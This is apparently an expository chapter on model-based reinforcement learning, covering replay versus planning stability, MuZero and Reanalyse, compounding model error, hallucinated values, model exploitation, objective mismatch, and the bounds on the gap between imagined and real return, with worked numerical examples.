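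Van Hasselt and colleagues stated two propositions about linear TD prediction. One is that learning is stable if the agent replays transitions uniformly from a buffer of whole episodes. In a whole episode, the agent leaves every state it enters, except the last. A state that often supplies targets is therefore updated equally often. The earlier example, in which a single weight grew without limit, broke this condition because the agent had stored the step into the second state but not the step out of it.

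Learning can be stable and still give the wrong values for the current policy. The replayed data comes from a mixture of all the policies that filled the buffer, which is why replay could pull V(C) towards 0.81 for a robot that no longer went left. The proposition also does not cover prioritised replay, which samples unevenly, or the maximum in Q-learning.

According to the other proposition, learning can diverge if the agent draws the same stored states but generates their successors with a learned model. The model may often generate states that are rare or absent in the buffer. The agent then uses the values of these states in its targets but seldom or never updates them.

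Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with two states that have a single feature x, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The estimated values are therefore w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is w = 0, and γ is 0.99. From either state, the chance of moving to state 1 is p. An update from a state with feature x to one with feature x′ changes the weight by

αw(γxx′ − x²)

On average, each update multiplies the weight w by 1 − αA, where α is the step size and A is the average of x² − γxx′. If A is positive and α is small, w shrinks towards zero. If A is negative, w grows.

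When the agent samples both states equally, the average of x² is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and the average of x is 1.5. The average next feature is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, so

A = 2.5 − 0.99 × 1.5 × (2 − p)

With p = 0.5, A is about +0.27 and the weight shrinks. If a model gives p as 0.1, A is about −0.32 and the weight grows. The table shows the effect of 100 average updates with a step size of 0.1, starting from w = 1.

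| Chance of moving to state 1 | Share of updates made in state 1 | A | Weight after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | +0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 50% | −0.32 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 10% | +0.13 | 0.28 |

The last two rows use the same dynamics, but only the one with equal sampling diverges. An agent that followed those dynamics would spend 10% of its time in state 1, and sampling the states at that rate makes learning stable. Divergence therefore comes from a mismatch between the sampling and the dynamics, whether or not the dynamics are accurate. If the true chance of moving to state 1 were 0.1, an agent with a perfect model would still diverge if it sampled both states equally. An agent with a wrong model is stable if it samples states as often as that model would visit them, although it learns the wrong model's values.

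A small buffer can produce a mismatch by chance. If p really is 0.5, the weight grows when state 1 makes up more than 68% of the stored states. This happens in about 17% of buffers with ten independently drawn states and about 0.02% of those with 100, even if the agent generates successors with a perfect model.

Linear Dyna's condition on F rules out the diverging case. The least-squares fit to equally weighted data from the two states gives F = 0.9 when p is 0.5 and F = 1.14 when p is 0.1. The second value exceeds the limit of 1, and under that fitted model the feature grows by 14% at every step. If the data instead contains state 1 only 10% of the time, as the dynamics would produce when p is 0.1, F is about 0.98 and planning is stable whichever features the agent draws.

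Van Hasselt and colleagues discuss three remedies for the general case:

- The agent can continue from the states that the model generates and update those too, so that its sampling matches the model's dynamics. However, the generated states tend to become less realistic with each step.
- It can use multi-step returns, which rely less on bootstrapping. Returns from complete episodes do not diverge, but they vary a great deal from one episode to the next.
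- It can use an algorithm designed for stable off-policy learning, although many of these work only with linear values.

An algorithm that can diverge does not always do so. For example, SimPLe, a model-based agent for Atari games, was stable enough to learn from very little play.

### SimPLe and Rainbow on 26 Atari games

In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe (simulated policy learning), which trained a large neural network to predict the next screen of a game and updated its policy only with data from that network. With 102,400 real interactions per game, or about two hours of play, SimPLe performed relatively well and appeared to learn much more from its data than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did.

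Van Hasselt and colleagues found this surprising because, by their argument, replay should do at least as well. They noted that Rainbow's standard settings were meant for 50 million interactions. In two hours of play, Rainbow began learning only after 20,000 interactions and updated only once every four steps. They changed it to start learning after 1,600 interactions, update at every step and use 20-step returns instead of 3-step ones. They also used a smaller network and a higher learning rate, but did not tune the settings exhaustively.

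| | SimPLe | Tuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Real interactions per game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Source of training data | learned model | replay buffer |
| Transitions sampled for training | 15.2 million | 3.2 million |

Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after about 70,000 interactions and finished with a median roughly 25% higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that Rainbow did better in 17 of the 26 games, although the scores in their appendix show it ahead in 16. The differences were large in both directions. On Hero, Rainbow scored 6,857 and SimPLe scored 1,295, but on Pong, Rainbow scored −19.3, barely better than random play, while SimPLe scored 5.2.

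The settings explain much of Rainbow's improvement. It did much worse with 5-step returns, though still about as well as SimPLe. Results with 10-step and 20-step returns did not differ significantly. Updating at every step worked much better than updating every four steps, even when the less frequent updates used minibatches four times as large and so replayed the same number of transitions.

The experiment shows that replay performs better than the original comparison suggested. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because the two agents also used different learning algorithms. Long returns may have helped Rainbow by reducing its reliance on bootstrapping. The stability proposition does not apply to Rainbow, because it used prioritised replay.

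The result is now mainly of historical interest. Both agents' median scores were below a fifth of the human level. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a model-based agent that achieved a median of 116% of the human level and a mean of 190% on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows about the same amount of play. Later versions of Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined trajectories, have also achieved strong results. These agents overturned the 2019 ranking, but they use their models differently from the one-step method that van Hasselt and colleagues criticised. EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, uses its model for search.

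### Planning backwards from real states

Forward planning with an inaccurate model gives real states wrong values, which researchers call *hallucinated values*. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest planning backward instead. The agent takes a real state from its buffer, generates a state and action that might have led to it, and updates the value of that imagined pair. If the model is wrong, the imagined state may not resemble any real one, so its value may never affect what the agent does.

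The idea was tested in the four-rooms grid world with three agents, which applied tabular Q-learning to replayed transitions, forward predictions and backward predictions respectively. Moves were reliable in one version of the grid world, while in the other each step had a 20% chance of taking the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

Backward planning learned faster than forward planning in both versions. When moves were reliable, backward planning kept up with replay early on but did slightly worse later. Forward planning started slowly and caught up with replay after about 2,000 episodes. Neither kind of planning ended up ahead of replay. When moves were unreliable, forward planning never reached the best policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest this happened because the model sampled the reward and the next state separately, which can produce combinations that never occur.

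The initialization of both models probably contributed to forward planning's slow start. Each model began with a count of one for every outcome. With 100 possible next cells, one real observation raises the correct cell's probability to only 2/101, or about 2%, so most early forward predictions are wrong. The backward model became less useful later because a state's likely predecessors depend on the policy, and the model's counts still included many transitions from the long early episodes.

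The experiment supports backward planning but does not directly test the explanation for it. The model could output only cells of the grid, so a wrong predecessor was still a real cell, and updating it could do harm. With a neural network, even an update to an impossible state changes weights that real states share.

### Searching with a model in MuZero

An agent can also use a model to choose its next action without storing the predictions as experience, as the agent that searched ahead in the four-room world did. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) applied this approach on a large scale in MuZero.

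MuZero converts its recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. Its model predicts the reward and next hidden state for any action, and another part of the network estimates the value and a suitable policy at each step. The hidden state does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, so it can omit details that do not help with these predictions.

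MuZero chooses actions using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly follows promising sequences of actions through the model, 50 times per search in Atari and 800 in board games, and counts how often it visits each first action. It usually picks the action with the most visits or one with nearly as many. During training, it runs the model for five steps along the actions it took in the environment, and adjusts the network to predict the real rewards, the visit counts from its searches and the returns.

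In Ms. Pac-Man, replacing this training with Q-learning and removing the search slowed learning and greatly lowered the final score. But after training, MuZero played Atari games well with only one simulation per search, and using more than about 100 brought no further gain. The search therefore seems to help mainly by providing better training targets. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which removed or changed parts of MuZero in a range of tasks, similarly found that planning was most useful during learning, both for updating the policy and for collecting better data.

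### Recomputing targets with Reanalyse

MuZero's targets go out of date, because the search that produced them used an older network. *Reanalyse* repeats the search from stored states. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe the method in full:

1. Draw a stored trajectory and pick a moment in it.
2. Convert the real observations up to that moment into a hidden state with the current network.
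3. Run a tree search from there and use the new visit counts as the target for the policy.
4. Calculate a new value target from the next few stored rewards and a current estimate of the value after them.
5. Update the network towards these targets and the real rewards.

Suppose the corridor robot stored a visit to B when it still chose its actions at random. A search with the current model may now find that going right three times reaches the dock, so the policy target for B becomes going right, whatever the robot did then. Ordinary replay in DQN also recalculates its targets, but it looks only one step ahead, along the action the agent took. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Reanalyse as one of the main sources of data efficiency in methods like MuZero.

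Old actions cause no problem for the policy target, because the search compares actions afresh. They can still bias the value target, which in Atari adds up five rewards from the stored trajectory. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that using more real rewards seemed to help more than this bias hurt. Fedus and colleagues had found much the same with n-step returns in Rainbow.

The *Reanalyse fraction* is the share of training targets that come from stored data instead of new interaction. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied it to train with different amounts of play while keeping total computation constant. Across 57 Atari games, the median score was 127% of the human level with 20 million frames and a fraction of 99.5%. The median rose to 1,006% with 200 million frames and 1,332% with two billion. Even 20 million frames is about 50 times the 409,600 that SimPLe used.

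At a fraction of 100%, the agent learns entirely from a fixed log. In this setting, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search during training and search during play each contributed on 46 games. With both, the median score was 265%. It fell to 203% when the agent played from the learned policy without search, and to 173% when they kept search during play but replaced the Reanalyse policy targets with those of another offline method.

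Reanalyse does not add imagined states to the buffer, but the model's errors can still affect learning. If the model wrongly predicts a reward behind a wall, the search visits the route towards it more often, and the policy target for a real state shifts towards that route.

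## How model errors corrupt values and policies

Even a small error in a learned model can do disproportionate harm. The error can grow as the agent feeds the model's predictions back into it. It can also enter the value function when the agent updates the value of a real state towards the value of a state that does not exist. A policy can even learn to exploit the error, because training favours whatever earns reward in the model. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

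### Compounding error

To imagine several steps ahead, an agent gives the model its own last prediction as input. From the second step on, the model therefore starts from a slightly wrong state and adds a new error. The growth of the old error depends on the *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the one-step error is at most ε for every state and action, the error after n steps of a fixed action sequence is at most

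ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

Each term is the error from one step, stretched by all the steps after it. With ε = 0.01, the bound is:

| L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 455 |

When outcomes depend on chance, the theorem measures error as the average distance probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. Training a smoother model can therefore limit the error's growth, provided this does not raise the one-step error too much.

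The bound is a worst case, although deterministic linear models can reach it. But its assumptions are optimistic. A model trained on real states may have a much larger error on the unusual states that its own predictions lead to, so a small ε may not hold everywhere. The theorem also does not cover policies that respond to the state, which will choose different actions in the imagined state than in the real one.

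Avoiding long rollouts altogether also means losing their benefits. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018) found that longer rollouts greatly improved learning when the model was perfect. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed a compromise in which the agent learns how quickly the model's error builds up from each state and adjusts its planning horizon to match.

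### Training a model on its own predictions

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and gains 10 for each hit, plus another 10 if the bullet hits the target's moving bullseye. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving.

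This should make the agent miss only some of the bullseye bonuses. But even the model with the lowest possible one-step error misplaces a few bullseye pixels and produces an image that the game would never show. The model wasn't trained on such images, so its next prediction is worse. Within a few steps the targets themselves disappear from the predicted images, and the model is useless for planning.

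Talvitie's remedy, *Hallucinated Replay*, runs the model and the real environment side by side with the same actions. When the model has drifted to a wrong state z while the environment is in s, the agent trains the model to predict, from z, the real state that follows s. The model still makes the same errors from real states, but it learns to recover from them.

In Shooter with moving bullseyes, planning failed with a conventionally trained model but worked well with one given hallucinated training. When the bullseyes stayed still, the model could represent the game exactly, and conventional training did better.

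The method also has trouble with random environments. Suppose the environment flips a coin that lands heads and stays that way, while a perfect model's imagined coin lands tails. Training then penalises the model for correctly predicting that tails will stay tails.

Training one model on its own long rollouts can also be unstable. Each correction changes the states that the model generates next, and correcting a large error can cause worse ones. In Talvitie's test, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even though a perfect model was available. Using a separate model for each step of the rollout prevented this. Shorter training rollouts also helped, but without a guarantee.

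### Hallucinated values

A single imagined step can do harm if it ends in a state the agent can never reach. The value of that state depends on how the designer initialised the value function and how the function generalises, and no real experience corrects it. Aminmansour and colleagues call such values hallucinated, and they also apply the term to the values of states the agent visits too rarely to learn about. Their *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis* is that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning.

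Suppose the corridor robot has learned the correct value of 0.729 for going right in A. Its neural-network model has learned that going left moves the robot back one cell, and it wrongly predicts that going left in A leads to a cell Z behind the wall. The values in Z are still at their starting level of 1.

With a step size of 1, a planning update sets Q(A, left) to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot turns left and hits the wall. The real transition lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the next planning update raises it to 0.9 again. Without planning, hitting the wall three times would lower the estimate to 0.656 and the robot would go right, but with planning it keeps hitting the wall until the model includes the wall.

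A hallucinated value that is too low can last even longer because the agent avoids the action that would reveal the error, as in Sutton's shortcut test.

### Four ways to plan with a model

Aminmansour and colleagues classify Dyna methods by whether the model runs forwards or backwards and whether the updates use one step or several.

| Model | Update | State whose value changes | State that supplies the target value |
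|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | One-step | each state along the rollout | the next imagined state |
| Forward | Multi-step | the real starting state | the last imagined state |
| Backward | One-step | each imagined predecessor | the state just after it |
| Backward | Multi-step | each imagined predecessor | the real state where the rollout began |

Forward methods update the values of real states towards the values of imagined ones. The one-step version also updates the imagined states' values, so it may eventually correct them. The multi-step version updates only the value of the real starting state, so in this design it never corrects the imagined states' values.

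Backward planning is safer, but one-step updates can still make the robot choose the wrong action. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the robot reached A by going right from Z. The update sets Q(Z, right) to 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66, which is harmless because the robot is never in Z. One step further back, the model may predict that the robot reached Z by going left from A. A one-step update then sets Q(A, left) to 0.9, because the other action in Z still has a value of 1. A multi-step update skips the value of Z and uses the real state at the end of the rollout, which gives 0.9² × 0.729, or about 0.59. This is slightly below the true value of 0.656, and the robot still goes right.

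Prioritised sweeping is a one-step backward method. Aminmansour and colleagues found no earlier Dyna method that combined a backward model with multi-step updates, and proposed one called *Multi-step Predecessor Dyna*.

### Tests of the hypothesis

The first test of the four methods used BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border of unreachable cells. The model was perfect except that it let the agent walk into the border, and all values started at 1. Each agent ran for 250,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs with the best settings for each method.

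Both forward methods and the one-step backward method improved slightly, then plateaued. After 100,000 steps, their value functions still had high values beside the border, and the agents kept heading there instead of to the goal. Multi-step Predecessor Dyna earned much more reward, as did a one-step backward agent that stopped after one imagined step and therefore used only real states for its targets. These two agents shared little except the source of their targets, which supports the hypothesis. But the researchers had built the flaw and the misleading values into the test.

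Three standard tasks provide a fairer test. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole, in Puddleworld it crosses a field of puddles, and in Catcher it catches falling objects. The models were neural networks trained on 100,000 real transitions and then held fixed, and the initial values were random. Multi-step Predecessor Dyna did best on all three tasks. In Puddleworld and Catcher, the other three methods did worse than Q-learning without planning, so their imagined data harmed learning.

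The agent that stopped after one backward step did well on Cartpole and Catcher but worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, so avoiding hallucinated values was not enough on that task. Some of the multi-step method's advantage probably came from passing reward information back to earlier states faster. When the agents also retrained their models every 32 steps, the multi-step method still did best on Puddleworld and Catcher, while the methods ended with more similar performance on Cartpole. The best backward rollout length varied by task.

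### Model exploitation in Doom

A policy can also exploit a model without using a value function. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They collected 10,000 rollouts with random actions and used them to train one network to compress each screen into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed screen and whether the agent would die.

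They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned game, which they called a dream. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and kept adjusting it towards those that survived longest. The algorithm used only total scores, so it did no bootstrapping.

In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. It could also make a forming fireball vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which made such tricks easier to find.

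Ha and Schmidhuber made their learned model harder to exploit by raising its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it samples its next prediction. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
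| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the dream monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have survived in the dream. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared and moved less predictably, so a trick that relied on one exact prediction no longer worked reliably. But too much randomness made the dream too hard to learn from.

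Ha and Schmidhuber could not have used the dream scores to choose the best temperature, because those scores rank the settings almost in reverse order of real performance. They had to test the settings in the real game. *Physical AI* similarly notes that evaluating a robot policy learned in imagination still requires real or held-out interaction.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

An agent can exploit a model's errors even when the model is not badly biased. Suppose it compares 100 policies that would all earn 10 in reality, and the model's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. The policy that looks best will appear to earn about 15 on average, or about 17.7 if the agent compares 10,000 policies. A more thorough search therefore makes the imagined score less trustworthy. Real policies also differ in how far they take the agent from its training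 data, and the model's estimates are usually least accurate for those that take it furthest.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) focuses on cases where uncertainty about the model reverses the ranking of two policies, so that the one that is better in the model is worse in reality. Overestimating every policy equally would do no harm, because the agent would still choose the best one. The paper compares such reversals to the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that a policy based on an estimated model of the economy can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

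*GroundedDream* (2026) tested how well world models for robots rank policies. The researchers ran several training checkpoints of one policy in each world model and in a simulator, from the same starting conditions. Two of the models, including Ctrl-World, consistently overestimated success, most of all for the weaker checkpoints, which made good and bad policies look more alike. A likely cause is that models trained mainly on successful demonstrations rarely predict failures. The GroundedDream model, which the researchers had aligned with the physical dynamics, came closer to the simulator's results on all three tasks, though they did not compare it with real robots in this test.

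A planning agent does not always exploit its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. Its predicted and actual returns differed little on the only task where the researchers compared them, swinging up a two-part pendulum. They attribute the small gap to the short horizon and the replanning, which lets the agent correct for model errors before they build up.

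### When a more accurate model gives a worse policy

Making the model more accurate is an obvious response to all three problems, but it does not always improve the policy. Suppose the corridor robot can choose between two models. The first is right about seven of the eight state–action pairs, but it predicts that going right in D leaves the robot in D, so planning with it finds no reward anywhere. The second is right about only five pairs, because it predicts that going left never moves the robot, yet planning with it gives the best policy.

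Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is usually trained to maximize the likelihood of the observed next states, while the controller's objective is reward. They compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. The controller tended to earn more reward with models that assigned higher likelihood to data from expert trajectories, though with a lot of scatter. Likelihood on data from the whole state space had no clear relationship to reward.

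In another experiment, an algorithm altered a pole-balancing model to lower the controller's reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. It adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a model can have a serious flaw that its likelihood doesn't reveal, but not that ordinary training often produces such flaws.

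One proposed remedy gives more weight to training data near the best trajectory. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Training only on data very close to that trajectory made performance worse because the controller could not handle small deviations.

In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the many solutions proposed since then and still described the best way to learn a model as unresolved. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable in a single task, where a model needs to be accurate only near the current policy's path, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

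### Modelling only what matters to values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a model by the updates it produces instead of the states it predicts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if

E[ r + γv(s′) ]

is the same under both models in every state, for every policy and every value function v in those sets. The corridor model that is wrong about going left is value equivalent to the real corridor for the policy of always going right. Similarly, a model need not predict a flickering lamp if the lamp has no effect on value.

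As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models match all the required updates. A world with 100 states and four actions has 40,000 transition probabilities. Matching the updates for ten independent value functions under every policy imposes 4,000 conditions, which leaves most of the probabilities free. With 100 independent functions, only the true model matches.

Grimm and colleagues proved that maximum-likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one, because it uses capacity on details that do not affect values. In two grid-like tasks and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when the models were small.

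Choosing the sets of policies and values is difficult because the agent does not know in advance which ones it will need. MuZero uses those that arise during its training. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extended the theory and linked it to MuZero.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared each model's predicted rewards with the real ones. The errors were close to zero for short rollouts but grew as rollouts got longer, even for the policy that had collected the data. They were larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits how much an agent can improve by planning alone.

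MuZero works despite this partly because its policy network guides the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and the value network, search failed completely in Breakout and one of the control tasks. Their results may not apply to agents such as EfficientZero, which train the model on additional objectives.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's training loss and related losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and they proposed corrections. They also found that correctly trained stochastic models have an advantage over deterministic ones, though deterministic models can be enough to predict values accurately.

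### Ensembles and selective planning

If errors are unavoidable, the agent can try to use the model only where it is reliable. A common method is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random weights and sometimes train on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce, so the agent can ignore predictions on which the networks disagree, or prefer policies that do well under all of them.

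Networks that are too small to represent the environment may all learn the same wrong predictions. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, studied this case with Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Their agent extended DQN by imagining a few steps from each real state and updating that state's value towards a weighted average of the multi-step targets. This could speed up learning when the model had 64 or 128 hidden units, but could cause learning to fail when it had 16 or 4.

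They then had the network predict its own error. For each input, it outputs a prediction μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

where y is the true outcome. If the network cannot reduce its error on some input, the lowest loss comes from setting σ² equal to the squared error. The agent adds up the variances along an imagined rollout and gives the h-step target a weight proportional to exp(−total variance / τ), with τ = 0.1. If the totals after one, two and three steps are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30, the targets get 58%, 39% and 3% of the weight.

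With this weighting, even an agent using the 4-unit model learned faster than DQN and performed as well in the end. When Abbas and colleagues used ensemble disagreement instead, the agent did about as well at first, but its performance collapsed later in training, presumably because the networks in the ensemble had converged on similar errors.

Disagreement reveals a lack of data, while the learned variance reveals a lack of capacity but is only a guess where there is no data. In an ensemble of 20 small networks, combining them tracked the true error better than either alone throughout training. However, this test used Acrobot, which is deterministic. In a random environment, the learned variance would also be high where the model correctly predicts an uncertain outcome, so the agent might reject accurate predictions.

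Among later methods, M2AC and MACURA use uncertainty to limit which imagined rollouts the agent trains on, while pessimistic methods use it to penalize the predicted reward. All of them need a threshold or penalty size. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the choice of threshold as an open question, because a strict one discards useful imagined data and a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict. It adds that checking whether imagined data stays close to real experience does not establish that training on it improves results.

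## Bounds on the gap between imagined and real return

An agent that trains on imagined experience can measure its policy's return in the model, but this may differ from the policy's return in the real environment. Researchers have proved many bounds on the difference. In most of them, the real return is at least the imagined return minus a penalty that grows with the model's error. With the discount factors and error rates common in practice, the penalty is often larger than any return the agent could earn.

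### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in their work on exploration. It compares a policy's value in the real environment with its value in the model.

The lemma measures the model's one-step error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a faulty dock opens on 20% of attempts, but the model predicts 30%. The model's probability is 0.1 too high for opening and 0.1 too low for staying shut, so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

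Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them correctly, and its total variation error is at most δ in every state. Deriving the bound then takes three steps.

1. The return can be at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The values of any two states therefore differ by at most this much.
2. One wrong prediction moves a probability of at most δ from some next states to others. This changes the expected value of the next state by at most δ/(1 − γ), or γδ/(1 − γ) after one step of discounting.
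3. The model can make an error of this size at every step. Adding up the discounted errors multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ), so the gap is at most γδ/(1 − γ)².

The factor is squared because each error can affect all later rewards, and the model can make a new error at every step. Errors of up to ε in the predicted rewards add only ε/(1 − γ), since a wrong reward does not change where the agent goes next.

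The third step overstates the damage. It allows the model to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without limit, although after 100 steps there would be none left to misplace. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much the real and imagined state distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, which gives a smaller bound:

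1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two bounds for an error of δ = 0.01.

| γ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No bound that uses only γ and δ can be smaller than this bound, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a robot stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of falling into a dead end with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is about 50.

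These figures are for a fixed policy. If the agent instead chooses the policy with the highest return in the model, its real return can fall short of the best possible by up to twice the gap, because the model may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the chosen policy's. Even the smaller bound then allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

Total variation can also exaggerate small errors in physical systems. If a model predicts with certainty that a robot arm will stop one millimetre from where it really stops, the two distributions have no overlap and the distance is 1. Asadi and colleagues' bound on compounding error avoids this by using a distance based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

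### When the policy changes

The simulation lemma needs a limit on the model's error in every state, but an agent can measure the error only on the data it has. A new policy may visit other states. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, dealt with this by adding a penalty for policy change. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

real return ≥ imagined return − C

C = 2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)

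where r is the maximum reward. The model error ε_m is the average total variation error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, at whichever time step is worst. The policy change ε_π is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the old and new policies' action probabilities.

With γ = 0.99, r = 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy change, C is 198. If rewards cannot be negative, the return lies between 0 and 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. C is twice the simulation lemma's 99 because the theorem also allows rewards as low as −r. Reducing C to 10 would require a model error of about 0.0005.

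Policy change increases C even more than model error does. If the model is perfect on the old data but the new policy chooses differently 1% of the time, C is 400. A corridor robot that switches from always going left to always going right in a single cell has a policy change of 1, the largest possible, and Q-learning routinely makes such switches.

### Rollouts that branch from real states

Janner and colleagues then considered shorter rollouts. In a *branched rollout*, the old policy acts in the real environment up to some point, and the new policy continues from there in the model for k steps. Combining terms in their Theorem 4.2 gives a penalty of

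2r [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) ]

The first term arises from using states that an older policy chose, and it shrinks as the rollout length k grows. The last term is the penalty for using the model, and it grows with k. The first imagined step lowers the first term by ε_π/(1 − γ), and later steps lower it by less. But every step raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is always more. The total penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, when the agent does not use the model.

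This happens because the theorem assumes that the model's error under the new policy could be as high as ε_m + 2ε_π. Theorem 4.3 instead uses the error under the new policy directly, written ε_m′:

2r [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ) ]

Here the first imagined step lowers the penalty only if the model error ε_m′ is less than the policy change ε_π. The table gives both penalties for γ = 0.99, r = 1, a policy change of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05 under either policy.

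| Imagined steps k | Penalty in Theorem 4.2 | Penalty in Theorem 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,040 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,070 | 1,990 |
| 10 | 2,349 | 1,909 |
| 69 | 4,490 | 1,690 |
| 200 | 10,308 | 2,268 |

The penalty in Theorem 4.3 is smallest for rollouts of about 69 steps, but it is still about 1,690, while the return cannot exceed 100. Dividing both errors by 169 would reduce the penalty to about 10 without changing the rollout length that minimises it, because that length depends only on γ and the ratio of the errors. The calculation therefore gives a specific rollout length even when the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, and that length may not work best.

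An agent also cannot know ε_m′ before it has tried the new policy. Janner and colleagues estimated it by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They proposed extrapolating this trend linearly to predict the error for a new policy. This prediction supports using the model, but it makes the bound an estimate rather than a guarantee. Their practical algorithm, MBPO, uses short branched rollouts.

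### What "monotonic improvement" assumes

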